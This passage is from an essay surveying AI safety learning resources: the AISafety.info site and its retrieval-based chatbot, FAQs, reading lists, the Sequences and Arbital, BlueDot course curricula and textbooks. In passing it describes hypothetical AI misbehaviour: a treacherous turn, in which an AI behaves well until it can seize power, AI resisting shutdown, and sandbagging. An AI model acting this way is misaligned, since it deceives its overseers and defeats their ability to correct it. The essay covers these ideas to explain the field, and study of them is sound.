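Without more money, the team committed only to finishing an improved chatbot and a video with Miles. Other work, including new articles, depended on further donations. The team told donors on the appeal's charity page, AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, that their gifts would allow the fellowships to continue. If the fellowships have stopped, the most likely reason is therefore lack of money, but the team did not say in either place when or why the last one ended.

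The site was still running in March 2026, when its home page had a three-minute survey about the site's priorities and a link to the donation page. Ashgro, an American charity, was the project's legal host. The home page credited a global team of specialists and volunteers but didn't give the number of staff or answers. The most recent firm count of answers seems to be about 300, from the 2023 funding request.

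The editors have added at least some material since then. Alignment Research Feed, a website that tracks new writing on AI safety, lists an AISafety.info answer to the question "What is a representation theorem?" dated 26 February 2026. Another answer uses the language model GPT-5.1 as an example, so somebody must have revised it in late 2025 or later. Two cases are too few to tell how many of the other answers are up to date.

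### How the chatbot writes an answer

The AISafety.info team built a chatbot, also called Stampy, for uncommon questions that the editors' written answers don't cover. In 2023 a LessWrong member called ArthurB had offered $5,000 for a program that could take newcomers through the common misunderstandings about alignment. By 13 April there were at least five prototypes, listed in the project's planning slides, *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023). The team built on one made by three students at McGill University and described in *Introducing AlignmentSearch* (Lemoine, Lemoine and Lee, 2023).

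A language model learns from a fixed body of text, so by itself it can't know about a paper published afterwards. It can also invent answers. Retrieval-augmented generation reduces both problems by finding relevant text before the model answers. *AI Safety Chatbot* explains the team's version. The first three steps prepare the collection, and the others happen each time somebody asks a question.

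1. A program downloads papers, books and posts, and stores each one with details such as its title and authors.
2. It cuts the text into passages of a fixed size. The McGill students used about 220 tokens, or roughly 165 words. (A token is a word or part of one.)
3. A second program, called an embedding model, turns each passage into a vector. This is a list of numbers that represents the meaning, so passages about similar things get similar lists.
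4. When a reader types a question, the embedding model turns that into a vector too.
5. The software finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's.
6. It puts those passages into a prompt with the question and instructions on how to cite sources.
7. A language model writes an answer from the prompt, with links to the sources.

The students paid only about $50 to turn 1.2 gigabytes of text into vectors, because OpenAI's new embedding model cost roughly 1/500 as much as the previous one.

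Suppose a reader asks, "Could an AI be dangerous without being conscious?" Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and none of them has an obvious meaning. For this example, let each vector have just three numbers, which represent how much the text is about danger, consciousness and computer hardware. The question's vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0). All the vectors have length 1, so a common measure of closeness, called cosine similarity, is simple to calculate. Multiply the matching numbers and add up the results:

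similarity = *q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + *q*₃*p*₃,

where *q* is the question's vector and *p* is the passage's. Identical vectors score 1, and vectors with nothing in common score 0. Here are three invented passages:

| Passage | Vector | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A. An AI that feels nothing could still harm people by pursuing its goals well. | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| B. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine is conscious. | (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 |
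| C. A data centre that overheats can be a danger to its staff. | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | 0.22 |

For passage A, the sum is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. If the software takes the best two passages, it sends A and B to the language model and leaves out C. The model might then write that an AI could do harm without feeling anything, citing A, and add that nobody can yet test a machine for consciousness, citing B. The second point is about consciousness but doesn't help answer the question. It appears only because the software takes two passages and B was the next closest.

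The launch version used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and offered three levels of difficulty. All three used the same passages but different instructions to the model about how to write. When an answer contained jargon such as "Goodhart's law", readers could hover over the term to see a human-written, one-sentence definition.

At first the chatbot always generated its own reply, then suggested further questions that the editors had answered. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, it now gives a human-written answer if one matches the question, and generates a reply only if none does. This was a sensible change, since reviewers have seen the editors' answers but nobody checks a generated reply before the reader sees it.

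### How a generated answer can go wrong

In 2026 the home page carried a warning that Stampy can be inaccurate and that readers should always verify its sources. Checking the sources catches some errors more reliably than others.

An old source is fairly easy to spot. The students used Kirchner and colleagues' dataset, which ended in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anyone who asked in spring 2023 how ChatGPT had affected the field would have received an answer based on text written before its release. The AISafety.info team arranged for the collection to take in new articles regularly, but it still contains old text, such as a file of Arbital pages with vocabulary that has since changed.

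If an old passage scores 0.95 and a newer one 0.93, the old one comes first. Every document in StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset*, the public copy of the collection, has a publication date, so the software could favour recent work, but the team mentions only similarity of meaning when describing the search.

Omissions from an answer are harder to notice. According to StampyAI, the collection contains between 10,000 and 100,000 documents. Many come from people already worried about AI, and the sources include Yudkowsky's blog and selected posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum. The McGill students removed LessWrong posts with negative karma so that the chatbot wouldn't repeat foolish ones. This filter would remove bad posts, but also any that members had voted down because they disliked the conclusion.

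Even a fairly balanced collection can produce a one-sided answer. Suppose five passages by people who expect a catastrophe score between 0.91 and 0.96, while a critic's passage scores 0.90. If the software takes the top five, it leaves out the critic. A careful reader could check all five citations, find each accurate, and still not learn that anyone disagrees. In the appeal for donations, the team described its unfinished project as a chatbot "that MIRI is happy with". It didn't explain what MIRI wanted, but satisfying an institute with strong views is a different aim from representing all the major positions.

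The model can also misread a passage, and cutting documents into pieces makes this more likely. If a writer spends 200 words setting out an opponent's argument before rejecting it, a 165-word passage may contain only the opponent's argument. The students attached the author and title to every passage so that users could ask for a particular researcher's views. This is usually useful, but here the chatbot would probably credit the writer with the opponent's view. The link would lead to a real article by that writer, so the reader would have to read past the quoted part to discover the mistake.

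There seems to be no published test of how often any of this happens. The students judged informally that their chatbot's answers were far better than those of ChatGPT without the collection, and at least as good as those of GPT-4 or Bing. But one commenter who asked it why people think AI is an existential risk got a poor reply. It mentioned a self-improving AI turning humans into paper clips, without explaining why an AI would do that, then moved on to people who aren't worried. The students agreed that the chatbot sometimes had trouble with basic questions, but thought the problem was very solvable.

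The AISafety.info team collected complaints through a form called Stampy Chatbot Issues, where readers enter the question, the answer and the citations. These complaints help developers fix specific faults, but the team can't calculate an error rate from them, because most readers who get a bad answer won't report it or may not notice. The team also logged every conversation, so it could have drawn 100 questions at random and paid specialists to check each sentence of the replies against its source. At the fellowships' pay rate, a week of one person's work on this would have cost less than $600.

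### Can AI be dangerous without being conscious?

The consciousness question is also a good test of the human-written answers, because many people know AI risk from films in which a machine becomes conscious and turns on its makers. A sceptic may conclude that a system with no inner life is less likely to escape human control. An opinion article in Scientific American describes this objection and replies that a nuclear bomb can kill millions without being conscious. But the sceptic presumably already accepts that unconscious things can be deadly, and the bomb example doesn't show that they can escape control, since a bomb doesn't try to.

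AISafety.info has a better reply, which exists in two versions. The apparently older one, *Is AI safety about systems becoming malevolent or conscious?*, explains that storytellers like villains but experts generally aren't worried about evil machines. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the main concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A system might become extremely good at achieving its goals while giving no weight to human life. It could then kill people much as people kill insects, as a side effect of doing something else.

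The newer version, AISafety.info's *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?*, is more than twice as long and takes the film plot more seriously. It acknowledges that researchers do worry about events that vaguely resemble a machine waking up. An AI could quickly become much more intelligent, act more independently, or learn more about its own situation. It could also behave well for strategic reasons until it saw a chance to seize power, which researchers call a treacherous turn.

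The editors then argue that these changes have no clear connection to consciousness. A programmer can turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the most effective decision and having it carry out each decision. It isn't clear how putting a program in such a loop would give it feelings.

The newer answer is more persuasive because it covers what the films get partly right. It also includes phrases such as "as of 2025", which show readers how old the information is, but someone has to keep revising it.

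A sceptic who believes that human-level intelligence requires consciousness could still reject it, because they will expect the programmer's loop to produce either a conscious agent or an incompetent one. The editors treat competence and experience as separate, but don't argue for this at any length.

They also leave out an opposing argument, made in the forum post *The Unconscious Superintelligence*, that a lack of consciousness would itself make AI more dangerous. A system without feelings could have accurate information about suffering but no intuitive sense of why it matters, so it might decide to drug everyone if told to maximise happiness. According to the post, it would also lack the instinct for self-preservation that keeps conscious beings away from very risky plans. This last claim is doubtful, because a system can't achieve its goals if it is destroyed, so it would have a practical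 reason to protect itself even without the instinct. Omitting one forum post hardly breaks the promise to cover the major positions, but readers of the site's answer wouldn't learn that anyone holds this view.

AISafety.info covers the moral side of the subject in a separate answer. *Are AIs conscious?* says that accidentally creating systems that could suffer would be a moral disaster, and that ideally people would wait until they understood enough to avoid it. Because the answer is separate, readers can go straight to it if they care about the welfare of machines, or skip it if they only want to know about the danger.

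### FAQs with a single point of view

Other FAQs don't try to speak for the whole field. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, wrote the *Superintelligence FAQ* in 2016. Its numbered questions read like a sceptic's interruptions in a conversation. After the definition of superintelligence, for instance, the sceptic says it sounds a lot like science fiction and asks whether anybody thinks about it in the real world. Alexander replies that Google had bought the AI company DeepMind two years earlier and agreed to set up an ethics board.

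A person can read the whole text in order and in one voice, which is difficult on a site with hundreds of answers by different writers. But the text has not been updated since 2016. An editor later added a note warning that it was several years out of date and lacked information on "modern systems like GPT-4", but still recommended it as an introduction. The note also needed updating by 2026, when GPT-4 was more than three years old.

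Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, along with online answers. The title summarizes the book's argument, and MIRI (2025) calls the book its major attempt to warn policymakers and the public. The answers are arranged by chapter, so they work best for people who have the book.

In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares address a doubt that AISafety.info's editors leave unanswered, which is whether an AI could be effectively intelligent without being conscious as humans are. They distinguish several meanings of "consciousness", focus on subjective experience, and argue that AI probably doesn't need it. They then discuss the ethics of AI and whether AI systems should have rights.

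They write "we think" throughout, which makes clear that the text is not a neutral survey. Their bias is therefore easier to allow for than any bias in AISafety.info, where the editors present the text as the views of researchers in general. They also had more help with their website. Lightcone Infrastructure (2025), the organisation that runs LessWrong, built the site and the online materials. Lightcone was seeking about $2 million that year, mostly to develop LessWrong and related projects, and one copy of its fundraising page shows $1,457,155 raised.

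## Sequences and reading lists

Whoever compiles a sequence or reading list decides what readers should read next and when, if ever, they will see an objection, whereas readers of AISafety.info choose for themselves which question to open next.

An index involves far fewer of these choices. LessWrong's *AI Alignment Intro Materials* is a tag page for people who already think AI is a risk and want to learn more. In one copy, the first three posts are a 39-minute technical paper, Scott Alexander's 2016 FAQ, and a link to a piece of online fiction about corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off). Nobody ordered them so that each would prepare readers for the next.

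### Yudkowsky's Sequences

The field's best-known reading order is the Sequences, which Yudkowsky wrote as blog posts between 2006 and 2009. In 2015 they became an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. LessWrong's *Rationality* lists the ebook's 333 essays, which are grouped into 26 sequences, lettered A to Z, and six larger books.

Yudkowsky's *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* starts with cognitive biases, the systematic errors in human thinking, rather than with AI. It then covers evidence, self-deception, evolution, the use of words and quantum physics. Value theory, which bears directly on what goals an AI should have, is sequence V, the 22nd of 26. The online edition links to several other reading orders.

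Few newcomers will read 333 essays, although one enthusiast points out in *Read The Sequences* that reading them all in a year takes slightly less than one a day. The LessWrong team therefore picked 50 "highlights", which it estimates take eight hours to read. At the same pace, the whole book would take about 53 hours.

The six parts of the highlights cover examining one's own thinking, common failures of reasoning, the laws of correct belief, the limits of scientific method, concepts and words, and motivation. The team's descriptions of these parts don't mention AI. Yet LessWrong recommends the full book to people who want to understand existential risk, among other subjects, and MIRI recommends it in its guide for new researchers as an explanation of much of the philosophy behind the institute's view of AI.

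The essays' influence on readers' ideas about AI was probably indirect. Readers learned that laws determine the right belief for any given evidence, and that people constantly fall short of them. After 50 hours of reading, they could easily picture a very advanced AI as a reasoner that doesn't fall short. Arbital's page on this idea, "Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent", describes agents that, after enough optimisation, will look to humans as if they at least roughly follow Bayesian rules of belief and decision theory. Readers could come to assume this substantial claim about machines from essays that are mostly about people.

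### Two technical sequences

Later sequences dealt with narrower research problems and gave people terms for them. In 2019 MIRI began sending newcomers to *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, as an introduction to its theoretical work. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about. The sequence divides the problems this creates into four areas: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation (how an agent can trust a more capable successor) and subsystem alignment (how to stop the parts of an agent from working against the whole).

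Soares's *A Guide to MIRI's Research* illustrates the problem in decision theory with a few lines of code. A program called the universe offers three actions: One leads to a low outcome, Two to a medium outcome and Three to a high outcome. An agent inside the program wants the high outcome, but its faulty model of the world predicts that Two will produce it, so the agent chooses Two and gets the medium outcome.

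The agent seems obviously wrong not to have chosen Three, but it is a fixed part of a fixed program and will choose Two every time the program runs. To say what would have happened if it had chosen Three, someone has to imagine a different program and decide which other parts of it would also be different. Soares wrote that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to do this, even with full knowledge of the universe and unlimited computing power. Working through the example shows readers why "embedded" needs to be a technical term, while those who find the word in a glossary may think it just means that the software is installed somewhere.

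*Risks from Learned Optimization* came out in June 2019 as both a sequence and a paper. It deals with trained systems that pursue objectives of their own, and it popularized the term "inner alignment" for the problem of making those objectives match the one used in training. AI Impacts (2022) lists the paper version among its sources, alongside books and Richard Ngo's "AGI Safety from First Principles" (2020), which it cites as a LessWrong sequence.

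### The Arbital selection

Arbital's founders had wanted software to work out the best order for each reader, but when LessWrong imported Arbital's pages in 2025, its staff chose one order for everybody. *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* explains that the pages had no set order, so the staff selected about twenty that seemed most engaging and valuable, then arranged them according to their own taste and comments from paid test readers. They aimed to put the most appealing pages first, as long as nobody who started at the top would miss a major prerequisite.

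The published list has 38 entries, 19 in each of two tiers. The second tier is for good pages that are harder or of less general interest. The staff didn't explain each placement, so the last column of this table is an interpretation of how the first six pages fit together.

| Place | Page | Main idea | What it supplies to the next page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI safety mindset | Building a very powerful AI that is also "nice" takes a particular way of thinking | The habit of asking how a design could fail |
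| 2 | Convergent instrumental strategies | Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off | A motive for an AI to behave well only while it is weak |
| 3 | Context disaster | Good behaviour in training may not continue once the system is smarter or in use | The possibility that an AI's goals are not what its makers thought |
| 4 | Orthogonality thesis | An agent of any intelligence could have any kind of goal | A reason not to expect greater intelligence to correct a bad goal |
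| 5 | Hard problem of corrigibility | It is difficult to build an agent that regards itself as unfinished and in need of outside correction | A safeguard for developers who might have chosen the wrong goal |
| 6 | Coherent extrapolated volition | This is the goal to give an AI if its makers are extremely confident that they can align it | |

The seventh page replaces the vague phrase "smarter than you" with a more exact idea, efficiency. An efficient agent never makes a mistake that you could have predicted. The eighth page discusses whether a corporation is a superintelligence. A company isn't efficient in this sense if outsiders can foresee some of its mistakes, however much it knows.

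The order is less careful elsewhere. The page that introduces corrigibility is fifteenth, ten places after the page on the hard problem of corrigibility. "Advanced agent properties" appears in both tiers. The second tier opens with three pages of pure mathematics, on uncountability, the axiom of choice and category theory, before returning to AI.

The staff also reversed the order used in the Sequences, where Yudkowsky taught people to reason about evidence long before he discussed value theory. In the Arbital selection, AI comes first and the guide to Bayes' rule, which teaches readers how to weigh evidence, is seventeenth. This suits readers who came because they were worried about AI, but they have to evaluate sixteen pages of argument before they reach that guide.

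Objections can appear long after the claims they address. One counterargument to the orthogonality thesis is that an agent that values resources for their own sake will always be better at acquiring them than one that wants them only to make something else. If so, the most capable agents could not have just any goal. The thesis is on page 4 and the reply to this counterargument is on page 37, so someone who stops after the first tier will have accepted or rejected the thesis without reading that exchange.

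The selection also leaves out whole kinds of alignment work. Arbital's authors wrote these pages between 2015 and 2017, so the pages don't cover today's language models. The titles also don't include interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained model), learning from human feedback or government policy, though people were already working on all three. None of the 38 titles refers to approval-directed agents, which Paul Christiano, who also wrote for Arbital, had proposed in 2014. These agents would take whichever action a person would rate highest after thinking about it at length. Most of the AI pages are about the theoretical difficulties of a powerful agent that pursues a goal, which was Yudkowsky's main subject. The staff note that neither he nor MIRI endorsed their selection.

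There is little evidence of how well the order works. A member who chose the list for LessWrong's curated posts said it helped them understand even familiar ideas such as corrigibility more clearly, but that is an experienced reader's opinion. The staff didn't publish how many test readers they had or what changes those readers asked for.

### Three lists for researchers

Several organisations had published reading lists by 2017, when the field was much smaller. Soares wrote his guide for people who wanted to join MIRI or understand its research. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley, published the *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials*, which divides the literature into 14 categories. Krakovna (2016), in *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research*, chose relevant or short works for people who wanted the main ideas.

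| | MIRI guide | CHAI bibliography | Krakovna's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item | A textbook on set theory | Andrew Ng's lecture notes on machine learning | A *New York Times* article about teaching AI systems to behave |
| Order | Basic mathematics, research topics, reasons to care | Background, broad perspectives, technical problems, social science | Reasons to care, overviews, technical papers |
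| Last update | A note in June 2022, but only light changes to the reading since 2015 | No date; the newest entries are from 2016 | October 2017 |

Soares assumed that readers of the MIRI guide already agreed with MIRI's mission, so he could put the reasons last. A sceptic would have reached the material on set theory and probability long before any argument for studying it. Krakovna assumed much less. She started with separate sections for general and technical readers, and included her own essay on why people who doubt that AI will suddenly improve itself should still care about safety.

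Only four works are on all three lists: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, MIRI's two research agendas (on the theory of agents and on machine learning), and "Corrigibility", a paper MIRI released to support the first agenda. Because three of the four came from one institute, the overlap is weaker evidence of general agreement than it looks.

The overlap is even smaller among the entries CHAI rated top priority. Its compilers scored entries from 1, the highest, to 5, and readers could hide entries below a chosen priority. They rated *Superintelligence* and the machine learning agenda 1, but "Corrigibility" and the agenda on agents 2, so a reader who asked for only the top priority would have seen two of the four.

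Krakovna left out some subjects, including interpretability and adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a system), because they were less neglected. She referred readers to CHAI's bibliography for those. That was sensible while both lists were current, but a reader now has to combine one list from 2017 with another whose newest entries are from 2016.

When MIRI announced its guide, it promised regular updates as new research appeared. Soares updated the guide in 2015 to match the institute's new papers, as he reported in *MIRI's technical agenda*. From mid-2015 to March 2019, the only major changes were two replaced textbooks, four additions and one removal. The institute then added a note at the top saying that the guide was old, and in 2022 it used a second note to advise readers to start with other resources, including some of its own.

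Krakovna's page is also out of date, though less obviously. The copy on the website of the non-profit Future of Life Institute shows only the first publication date, 29 February 2016, although many of the entries are from 2017. The catalogue entry for Krakovna's blog version (2017) mentions a newer list, but the institute's copy doesn't.

Lists like these can still have a large effect on a person's career. Soares's guide replaced a list of recommended courses by Louie Helm, and Soares credited that list with starting him on the path to becoming a MIRI researcher.

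More recent lists look very different. *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025), from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, opens with four texts from 2024 and 2025 about how quickly AI may progress and what might follow. The fourth is Ege Erdil's case that the most advanced AI is still decades away, so readers meet a serious disagreement early. Another version of the list, *10 essential resources for understanding advanced AI and its risks*, includes an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to explain why people are enthusiastic about building powerful AI.

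### For and against a canon

The Sequences were once the closest thing LessWrong had to required reading. When the site was in decline, Anna Salamon argued that the community needed such texts again. She wrote that when five members gathered, they could no longer assume they had all read the same posts, which made it harder to build on an argument or hold people to an earlier reply.

Ben Hoffman, in *Canons (What are they good for?)*, discusses her argument and separates three benefits that people tend to run together:

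1. A canon can teach basic skills and norms, much as professional training does. Two people who have read the Sequences can skip many steps in a conversation.
2. It can let people build on particular results without going over old ground.
3. It can get everybody to discuss the same text at the same time, as they might with a new episode of a television show. A deadline also encourages people to object now instead of putting it off.

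He thinks the first benefit takes by far the most time. By his estimate, the Sequences took a year of Yudkowsky's time, and reading them takes time too. If 100 newcomers each read the whole book in 53 hours, they spend 5,300 hours in total, compared with 800 for the highlights.

Hoffman doubts that a community needs a canon to get the second benefit. Academics build on earlier work by citing it, and an outsider can follow the citations without having read everything beforehand. He thought the community lacked an archive that brought blog posts and papers together and let readers see which works cited which. LessWrong's tags now do part of this job. Citations don't show beginners where to start, but a short reading list can, without anyone treating it as compulsory.

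Arbital's staff proposed a different solution in a plan that cites Hoffman's essay. They wanted to turn settled points and shared terms into connected explanations, so that members could send newcomers to the specific pages they needed. This would have spared newcomers most of the 53 hours, but it depended on volunteers to write the pages.

A canon can also make people too deferential. In the discussion thread *I'm way more skeptical than you about maintaining a canonical perspective*, a commenter quotes a writer called Jessica, who prefers to think of a group as many people reasoning separately and in good faith, not as members who immediately defer to an official view. She is writing about shared beliefs, not shared reading, and she still wants groups to make their information and models common knowledge so that people don't have to derive everything again. Members can share a standard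 text and still reason separately if they are willing to argue with it, but that is harder when they also recognise one another by their knowledge of it.

Insiders can also use a long canon to avoid critics, by telling them to read 333 essays before coming back. Sarah Constantin, whom Hoffman quotes at length, thought well-known people should answer strangers in public, even those who seem ignorant or foolish. She admitted that this was a poor use of a scientist's time from a selfish point of view, but believed somebody had to do it if science was to be more than a club for insiders.

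Hoffman thinks it is easier to form a community around a canon than to impose one on an existing community, so he suggests teaching the skills and norms you want and seeing who joins. He is probably right that this is easier, but people who find the texts unconvincing will mostly stay away, so agreement among those who join will be poor evidence that the texts are right. This is a bigger problem in AI safety, where people need to know whether their arguments about AI are sound, than in a college or a book club.

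Old canons also gather commentary. Hoffman gives the example of Judaism, where layers of interpretation came between readers and the text of the Bible. The same has happened to the Sequences on a very small scale. Besides the edited book and the highlights, there is *Rationality: Abridged*, meant as a common reference point, and *A summary of every “Highlights from the Sequences” post*. A reader wrote the latter after moving to Berkeley and hearing friends mention the essays for months. This reader expected the highlights to be a refresher but found plenty of new material, and several half-familiar ideas became much clearer. This is one reader's experience, but it suggests that people who know a canon by hearsay may know it less well than they think.

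By December 2024, there were enough study guides for an index to be useful to newcomers. One such index, *lots of links*, includes separate guides by John Wentworth, Lucius Bushnaq and others. Having competing lists limits the influence of any one compiler's taste, but it also sacrifices much of what Salamon wanted, since two newcomers may finish different lists with little reading in common.

The *AI Futurism Reading List* from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has a four-week core section with less than eight hours of reading per week. Its compiler says the selection reflects "my opinionated views of the field" and favours ideas that colleagues at Redwood use regularly. The compiler asks readers to consider whether they agree with each text and how well its predictions have held up, so an old text can be useful even if events have proved it wrong.

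## Course curricula and what newcomers take from them

Before 2020, people who wanted to learn about alignment were usually told to read everything on the Alignment Forum or talk to researchers. In *How educational courses help build fields*, a co-founder of BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs free AI safety courses, explains why neither worked well. Beginners couldn't tell the important posts from the half-baked ones. Researchers had to explain the same basics in call after call, and people who were afraid of looking foolish never asked for a call.

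One of BlueDot's co-founders had run a reading group on technical papers in Cambridge. Newcomers couldn't follow the discussion and didn't come back, while the regulars kept repeating the basics. Dewi Erwan, BlueDot's other co-founder, worked with Richard Ngo, then a PhD student at Cambridge, on a course to prepare people for the group. When the pandemic began, Erwan opened the course to applicants online, and 230 people applied for the second run. By late 2021 a single round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. The course was called AGI Safety Fundamentals, and according to BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the same team ran the February 2023 round under the BlueDot name.

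### The course in 2022

The late-2022 edition of Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* had an optional week on machine learning, seven weeks of other readings and four weeks for a project. Groups of four to six people with similar backgrounds met a facilitator for an hour and a half each week, after about two hours of preparation. The first half of the course covered reasons for concern about AGI, and the second half mostly covered technical proposals.

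The readings build on one another. The second week, for example, begins with reward misspecification, in which designers reward a system for the wrong thing. If they give a racing program points for hitting targets along the course, it may circle the same few targets forever instead of finishing the race.

Goal misgeneralisation comes next. Here the reward is correct, but the system learns a different goal. If a program is rewarded for reaching a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the level, it may learn to run right, and nobody would notice until the coin was somewhere else.

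The third reading is Bostrom's case for convergent instrumental strategies, which the second page in the Arbital selection also covers. If he is right, a system that has learned the wrong goal could seek power even if the goal sounds harmless. In one of the week's exercises, participants explain why the systems in the first reading don't show goal misgeneralisation. They can't do this if they have only memorised the two terms.

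### Two editions side by side

The current version, BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. Each participant joins about eight others for two-hour discussions. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* outlines six units, which this table lists beside Ngo's weeks.

| Late 2022 | Current course |
|---|---|
| Week 0: Machine learning (optional) | A separate two-hour course |
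| Week 1: Artificial general intelligence | No unit; BlueDot strongly recommends its AGI Strategy course first |
| Week 2: Goals and misalignment | Unit 1 |
| Week 3: Threat models and types of solutions | Units 1 and 5 |
| Week 4: Learning from humans | A lesson in Unit 2 |
| Week 5: Decomposing tasks for better supervision | Part of a lesson in Unit 2 |
| Week 6: Interpretability | Unit 4 |
| Week 7: Agent foundations | None |
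| Week 7: AI governance | Mostly in AGI Strategy |
| Week 7: Careers | Unit 6 |
| Week 8: Projects | A separate Project Sprint, for which people apply afterwards |
| None | Filtering training data (Unit 2), testing for dangerous behaviour (Unit 3), AI control (Unit 5) |

The course still covers six of the nine subjects in Ngo's weeks 1 to 7. AGI no longer has its own week, and the course no longer covers agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents that MIRI pursued. Governance is mostly in BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course, where *Unit 4* includes an open letter calling for an international AI treaty.

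The readings changed far more than the subjects. None of the 36 different core texts in Ngo's edition is among the 39 listed in ten lessons of the current course. The count for Ngo's edition leaves out the optional week and includes all three of the alternatives he offered on agent foundations. The count for the current course leaves out the case studies of individual companies, a lesson called "Break the kill chain" and the final unit on careers.

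One of the 36, Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like", is now optional reading in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1*. It describes two ways that misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra's "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" was further reading in 2022 and is now a core text. Most of the replacements were recent. In an edition from 2024 and 2025, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* still had Soares's "Four Background Claims", the first text of Ngo's first week, and *Unit 6* had "Zoom In", a 2020 article on how neural networks build up the features they recognise.

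Many of the new texts are about what existing systems have done. Ngo's participants played with GPT-3 and designed toy experiments that might reveal a misgeneralised goal. In the current course, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* has people who choose Anthropic as their case study read the company's reports on Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, two models from 2026. The unit's core readings on testing include one on whether models resist shutdown to preserve themselves or only because their instructions were ambiguous, a question that participants in 2022 could discuss only in theory.

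The emphasis on some subjects has also changed. Three of the five core texts in Ngo's week on supervision were about iterated amplification, a family of methods that break a hard task into parts small enough for people to check, and two were about debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* now makes debate optional reading. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* has core readings on coups, pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure, so the course now covers people who use AI to do harm as well as AI that pursues the wrong goal. The unit also introduces AI control, which means using a system safely even if it might be working against its users.

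### The organisers' reasons

BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* still had a unit on agent foundations, but the course had dropped it by the March 2024 round. A commenter on the co-founder's post thought this was reasonable, because slow theoretical work is less pressing if advanced AI might arrive soon, and many beginners would spend the week wondering why they had to learn it. Even so, the commenter was tempted to set up a separate course on conceptual alignment. The co-founder suggested first interviewing three to five experts about the story they would tell in such a curriculum. Ngo had warned participants in 2022 that researchers disagreed about how relevant agent foundations was to deep learning systems.

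Adam Jones, who worked on the curriculum at BlueDot, relied heavily on participants' ratings of each text. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reports an average of 4.35 out of 5 for core texts, from 6,118 ratings. An article about the chip maker Nvidia got only 3.7, and the team dropped it. Introductions to mechanistic interpretability were hard to find, and the existing one also got 3.7, so the team publicly asked for a better one. The staff wrote their own introduction to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check directly, because they thought no good one existed. Course organisers have a strong reason to reduce research debt when they need a text by a deadline.

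The organisers removed the machine learning week because participants confused it with the icebreaker session, which took place in the same week, according to BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024). That summer's round had a new session on robustness, unlearning and control. "What is AI alignment?" was the only session whose texts had an average rating of 4 or less, according to BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 retro*, and the staff admitted that the session's learning objectives weren't very clear.

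Organisers can learn from ratings which texts people enjoy and can follow, but a difficult text can be worth the effort. Moving a text to the optional list comes close to removing it. Jones found that a further resource rarely had more than 20 readers, though some participants may have read one without marking it off.

The organisers label their old editions clearly. Ngo's document opens with the word "ARCHIVED" and a warning that it is obsolete, and the 2023 page directs new readers to the newer course. Readers of the research guides from 2015 to 2017 had much less help. But BlueDot can't retire the copies that other groups have made. In autumn 2025 TAISI, a student group in Toronto, used a near-copy of the 2024 and 2025 outline, with a week on technical governance. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) has separate units on outer and inner alignment, the older names for reward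 misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. So two people who took "the fundamentals course" in the same year may have learned different material.

The student groups also changed how people studied. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* describes an earlier version of Ngo's curriculum for students at Harvard and MIT, who did all the reading during eight two-hour meetings. MIT's 2026 course likewise assigns no work between meetings. This gives everyone time to read the text but limits how much they can read.

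### Two textbooks

People can read a textbook at any time, without the scheduled meetings and facilitators that courses depend on. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* is a non-technical textbook with an online course. The Center's summary begins with how current AI systems work, then covers why many experts fear "severe societal-scale risks" and how society can manage them. The book's subject is therefore harm to society, whatever the cause. *Self study*, a directory of courses and books, lists malicious use, misalignment and loss of control among the book's topics, and describes the book as applying concepts from existing research fields.

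The AI Safety Atlas, a textbook from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), presents its subject through the research literature. *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025) describes the whole Atlas as a set of literature reviews. The chapter covers evaluations, the tests that developers and outside researchers use to find out what a model can do and how it behaves. It discusses the difficulty of proving that a model lacks an ability, the possibility that models deliberately perform badly (sandbagging), and the incentives for "safetywashing", or making work look more relevant to safety than it is.

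The Center's book suits readers who want to know why AI might be dangerous and what governments could do. Readers who already accept that AI might be dangerous and want to know the state of research would get more from the Atlas, though reviews of subjects as new as evaluations need frequent revision. The main text of CeSIA's online textbook also covers sceptics such as Robin Hanson and Richard Sutton, who see little difference between raising a child who later influences the economy and building an AI, based on human behaviour, that later runs it. BlueDot's governance course assigned an excerpt on rogue AIs from the Center's book, according to BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Fundamentals*.

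### Who finishes

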